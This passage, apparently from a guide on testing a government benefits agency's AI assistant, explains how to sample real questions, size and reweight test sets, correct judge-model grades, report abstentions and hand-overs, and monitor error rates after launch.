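| Payment dates and amounts | an unpaid bill | 3 | 75% |
| Eligibility | months without a benefit | 9 | 90% |
| Appeals | a missed deadline | 19 | 95% |

The panel won't agree on exact numbers. If its members give values from 5 to 12 for eligibility, for example, the agency should keep that range and check whether the disagreement affects the decision. The panel should include people who once gave up a claim after bad advice, since they know a harm that caseworkers rarely see.

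These penalties assume that an adviser replies correctly the next day. If the queue grows to three weeks, waiting does more harm and the penalties should be lower. The agency should also grade some of the advisers' replies, because referring a question to an adviser is a safeguard only if the adviser answers it correctly.

### Collecting and labelling questions

The best questions are ones people have actually asked. The agency can draw them from phone notes, emails and its website's search box, after removing personal details. None of these sources matches what people will type to an assistant, so the agency also runs a pilot in which claimants describe their problems in their own words. If it had no records, it would have to rely on the pilot for both the wording of questions and the first estimate of their mix.

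Few published benchmarks use random sampling. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% used at least some, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be at hand and another 27.0% did so in part. They give the example of a maths exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it won't predict how the model handles awkward ones.

IMDA suggests generating questions from an app's own documents, which takes little effort. But these questions will mostly have answers in those documents and will tend to share their vocabulary. A claimant is more likely to write "they stopped my money" than to ask about the suspension of an award. Generated questions can fill gaps in the stress set described below, but they shouldn't replace the sample of real questions.

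The agency takes one question from each conversation, together with the messages before it, because four questions from one person provide less information than four from different people. If errors within a conversation had a correlation of 0.2, then 1,080 questions, four from each conversation, would be equivalent to only 1,080 / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 675 independent ones. A full year of records covers seasonal questions, but recent records are closer to what people ask now. Williams and colleagues found that when OpenAI made forecasts from past conversations, using the most recent ones could reduce the error caused by conversations changing over time.

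Two advisers then label every question without seeing the assistant's reply, and a third settles disagreements. The label is one of four:

- The documents settle the question.
- The documents would settle it if the user supplied a missing fact, such as their age.
- The documents don't settle it, so it should go to an adviser.
- The question isn't about benefits.

For the first two, the advisers also record the correct answer or the missing fact, the passage that supports it and the date they checked the rule. Questions that advisers still can't agree on after discussion should be counted separately in the report, because scoring them against a single answer would count some of the advisers' disagreement as errors by the assistant.

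Wrong labels are especially damaging to measures of confidence. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in a customer-service benchmark that made agents look overconfident when they had confidently done the right thing. Almost every agent's confidence scores improved when the evaluation included only tasks with verified answers.

### Testing the product that people will use

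The agency tests the assistant on the website, with its final instructions, document search, filters and hand-over button. Drawing on a trial that paired 17 organisations using AI applications with 16 testing firms, the AI Verify Foundation (2025) stressed that connecting a model to existing data and systems adds points of failure. For example, the assistant might correctly decide to pass a question about a disability benefit to an adviser, but the form might drop the conversation. The adviser would then get an empty message, while a test of the model alone would record a success.

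Testers should follow each hand-over to an adviser until it appears on the adviser's screen. They should also open the site on a phone, where citations might be hidden in a menu that few people open.

If the results are poor, the agency can test the app's parts one at a time. IMDA recommends this even when the results look good, because an app can give a correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents, which suggests that the answer came from the model's training data.

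The team will want to improve the assistant's instructions after seeing mistakes, and it can use a separate set of practice questions for this. Once the team has used a question to revise the instructions, that question no longer tests how the assistant handles new questions, so the final test needs questions that nobody has used for tuning.

### How many questions

Suppose the agency expects about 10% of answers to be wrong and wants to know the rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of answers it needs is

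n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 864.

If the assistant answers about 80% of questions, the agency needs 864 / 0.8 = 1,080 questions. Halving the margin to 1 point would take four times as many. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. With a 10% error rate, the margin is about 8 points for 50 answers and about 4 for 200. Samples of that size are good for finding faults early but too small to forecast the error rate.

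Rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells 0.25% of the people it answers that they have no right to appeal. The chance of seeing this error at least once in n answers is 1 − 0.9975ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 1,200 answers. If the agency sees the error only once, it learns that the failure exists but not how common it is.

A footnote in IMDA's guide understates the number of prompts needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. It gives roughly 10,000, but the same formula gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%.

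### A separate set for rare and costly cases

The agency's advisers write 200 rare cases, because waiting for them to turn up in a random sample would be wasteful. In some, the user has two days left to appeal, is leaving a violent partner and can't give an address, or mentions suicide. In others, two official pages contradict each other or a rule changed last week.

IMDA recommends hard gates for the worst outcomes, meaning limits that no average score can offset. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, but a single case of harmful specialised advice warrants investigation whatever the overall score. The benefits agency can treat any response that wrongly denies a right of appeal the same way.

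The agency should never pool these stress cases with the representative sample. Suppose the assistant makes 60 errors in 860 representative answers (7%) and 60 in 200 stress cases (30%). The pooled error rate is 11%. If the advisers had written 400 stress cases and the assistant had failed at the same rate on them, the pooled rate would be 14%. Neither pooled rate describes the assistant's performance on the website, and the second is higher only because the advisers wrote more cases.

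Scores on stress tests are also hard to convert into rates in real use. Williams and colleagues tried this for GPT-5.4 by fitting the past relationship between results on OpenAI's hard prompts and rates in real use. For six of the nine kinds of harmful content they compared, replaying an ordinary random sample gave the better forecast.

If the agency knows how common a situation is, it can use the stress set to roughly estimate how many users will get a wrong answer. If 0.5% of users face an appeal deadline within days and the assistant gets the deadline wrong in 10% of the stress cases for that situation, about 0.05% of users would get a wrong deadline, or 10 people a month. The true number may be lower because advisers tend to write difficult cases.

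### Reweighting the results and making the decision

Appeals make up only 10% of the questions people ask, so a random sample of 1,080 would contain about 108 of them. The agency instead draws 360 questions at random from each type. Unlike added stress cases, these questions are still a fair sample within each type, and the agency knows how much weight each type should get. Advisers grade every answer by hand and count any definite answer as wrong if the documents don't settle the question.

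| | Payments | Eligibility | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real questions | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Test questions | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Answered | 324 | 288 | 252 |
| Wrong | 9 | 36 | 63 |
| Errors among answers | 2.8% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Correct answers per wrong one | 35 | 7 | 3 |
| The panel's penalty | 3 | 9 | 19 |

Adding up the columns gives 108 errors in 864 answers, or 12.5%, but that gives appeals far too much weight. To reweight, the agency multiplies each type's rates by its share of real questions:

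answered = 0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 85% of questions

wrong = 0.6 × 2.5% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 17.5% = 6.25% of questions.

The error rate among answers is therefore 6.25 / 85 = 7.4%, with a margin of about 1.6 points. The equal split also reduces the margin on the appeals result to about 5 points, compared with nearly 10 in a purely random sample of the same total size.

The last two rows of the table are nearly enough to decide which questions the assistant should answer, while the overall rate of 7.4% is not. Answering helps users on balance when the number of correct answers per wrong one exceeds the panel's penalty. Payments questions are well above that threshold and appeals questions are well below it, so the assistant should answer questions about payments but not appeals. Eligibility is close, because its ratio of 7 could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 10 given the sample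 size, and the panel's penalties ranged from 5 to 12. More test questions would narrow only the range for the ratio.

The agency had listed one safeguard in advance for this situation: an adviser reads every eligibility answer within a day and corrects mistakes. The panel thinks this would reduce the penalty to 4, so the assistant can answer eligibility questions in a limited release, as long as the agency has enough advisers to read the answers.

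### Using a judge model without trusting it too much

At five minutes per answer, grading 864 answers takes 72 hours. The agency can afford that once, but not after every change, so it wants a judge model for later tests. The judge's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers it passes. Both come from answers that people have also graded. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply a correction that dates from 1978. Written for error rates, it is

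true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity and flags 12.5% of answers in a retest, the corrected error rate is (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 10%.

The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because the agency has only estimates of the judge's sensitivity (s) and specificity (c). If the judge grades n answers and flags a share f of them, and people have graded a subset with w wrong answers and r right ones, the variance of the corrected rate e is approximately

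[f(1 − f)/n + e² × s(1 − s)/w + (1 − e)² × c(1 − c)/r] / (s + c − 1)².

The table applies this to a retest with 864 answers, of which advisers grade a random 200 and find 20 wrong.

| Method | Margin around a 10% error rate |
|---|---|
| The 200 hand grades alone | 4.2 points |
| With a judge of 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity | 5.4 points |
| With a judge of 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity | 3.1 points |

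The weaker judge makes the estimate worse than the hand grades alone, so the agency would do better to ignore it. Lee and colleagues also work out when a judge beats human grading. Other corrections can be more precise, but they can become biased when the mix of hand-graded answers differs from the mix in the test. This correction still works if only the share of wrong answers differs and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

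The judge's sensitivity and specificity may change when the assistant changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of hand grades for several models without justification. Suppose a new version of the assistant is still wrong 10% of the time, but its writing style leads the judge to flag more correct answers, so specificity falls from 95% to 90%. The judge now flags 17% of answers, and the old correction gives an estimated error rate of 16%, so the agency might reject a version that is as accurate as the old one.

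For rare failures, even a very good judge mostly raises false alarms. With a true rate of 0.25%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the judge flags

0.0025 × 0.90 + 0.9975 × 0.01 ≈ 1.2% of answers,

and about four flags in five are false. The correction formula is fragile here. If the true specificity were 98.8% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would come out at 0.47%, almost double the truth. The agency should have people read every flag instead, plus a random sample of unflagged answers, since the judge also misses one failure in ten.

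### What the report should contain

The agency publishes each result with its denominator, because "8% abstentions" could mean several things.

| Measure | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | all questions | 85% |
| Errors | answers | 7.4% |
| Needless abstentions | questions the documents settle | 8% |
| Missed abstentions | questions the documents don't settle | 33% |
| Completed hand-overs | abstentions | 80% |
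| Citation support | citations | 92% |
| Errors in English / other languages | answers | 6.8% / 13% |
| Outcome changed within five runs | repeated questions | 11% |

If 12 questions in 100 have no answer in the documents and the assistant answers 4 of them, those 4 account for nearly two-thirds of its 6.25 wrong answers. Recognising when the documents have no answer would therefore help it more than knowing the rules better. The hand-over row shows a separate fault, which is that one abstention in five never reaches an adviser, although the panel assumed that all of them would when it set the penalties.

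The difference between languages is uncertain because the 13% comes from only about 86 answers in languages other than English and has a margin of error of 7 points. The agency would need nearly 400 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 7% and 13%. If it knows that some claimants don't write in English, it should plan for this sample size before sampling.

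The last row requires asking the same question several times. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times on each of 14 models, and they argue that two systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose two systems are both right 90% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of the questions, so the agency can find those questions and send them to advisers. The other has a 10% chance of failing each time it answers any question, so in five runs it would fail at least once on about 41% of them. Repeated runs don't replace a large sample, though, because 173 questions asked five times still cover only 173 situations. NIST has used data from 22 language models to test a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is and separates the sources of variation in the scores.

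The report should also describe the worst errors individually, because an average can give a wrong office address the same weight as a missed appeal. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the Princeton group's customer-service tests, and the group discovered this only by analysing full transcripts. If the assistant's instructions contain a confidence threshold, Moon recommends also reporting whether the assistant's decisions change with that threshold and which questions it answers.

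### Checking the forecast

The test results predict that, with appeals going to advisers, the assistant will answer 78% of questions and get 5.8% of those answers wrong. The agency opens the assistant to one region for a month, and advisers grade a random sample of 600 answers. They find 51 errors, or 8.5%, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, so the predicted error rate was too low.

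The agency can then check how much of the difference comes from the mix of questions. In this region, 45% of questions are about payments, 45% about eligibility and 10% about appeals. Reweighting the original test to this mix gives a forecast of 7.4%, which is within the margin. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the larger share of eligibility questions, though the assistant may also be doing slightly worse than in the test.

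After a full launch, the agency keeps sampling answers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which draws on workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at NIST list how often to monitor as an open question. The agency can still calculate how likely a given schedule is to detect a rise in errors. Suppose advisers grade 200 answers a month and raise an alarm if they find 24 or more errors. If the true error rate stays at 8%, they will raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. If it jumps to 15%, they will have about a 90% chance of raising the alarm in the first month.

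That sample is far too small for the failure that occurs in 0.25% of answers. The judge can check all of the roughly 15,600 answers a month and flag about 190, which is few enough for advisers to read. Around 35 of those would be real cases, and the judge would miss about 4 more.

Some changes call for a new test even if the monthly figures look fine.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or instructions | both test sets and the check on the judge |
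| New search tool or large document update | both test sets, with citations |
| New benefit rates or rules | the labels first, then the affected questions |
| New language or group of users | a new sample from that group |
| Redesigned page | hand-overs and citations on the live site |
| Longer wait for an adviser | the panel's penalties and the decision |

A longer wait is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the assistant. The agency could use the old test results and still reach a different decision.

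### The cost of tailored tests

One objection is that few organisations have the staff time for all this, and that nobody could compare the results if they did. If two advisers each spend six minutes labelling each of 1,080 questions, labelling takes 216 hours. Grading takes another 72 hours, and writing 200 stress cases at half an hour each takes 100. The total is 388 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time, not including time to fix any faults. If fifty local agencies each used their own questions, an error rate of 6% at one and 9% at another might only mean that the second agency's questions were harder.

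A public benchmark is much cheaper than an evaluation built for one setting. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, presents automated benchmarks as particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they can't meet every objective. A general-knowledge benchmark won't show whether a deployed system's hand-over form drops messages.

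The best response is for the fifty agencies to share part of the work. They could maintain a common core of, say, 300 questions about national rules, with one set of labels and grading instructions, and each agency would add a sample of its own users' questions. Agencies could then compare their results on the core, and each could use its own sample to predict how its system will perform for its users. IMDA similarly recommends core benchmarks for common situations and custom tests for the rest, although several of its core benchmarks were still in development when it published the guide.

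Agencies can also share grading rules where their questions differ. The International Network advises evaluators to always score all systems the same way, but is more flexible about prompts and settings. Without shared rules for grading hedged answers, even results on the common core won't be comparable.

Questions in a shared core can leak into training data, so the agencies should keep some private and replace them regularly. Suppliers will also be tempted to advertise their core scores, because those are the scores buyers can compare. An agency deciding what its own assistant may answer should still give more weight to the local sample, even if it can manage only 200 questions, with a margin of error of 4 or 5 points.
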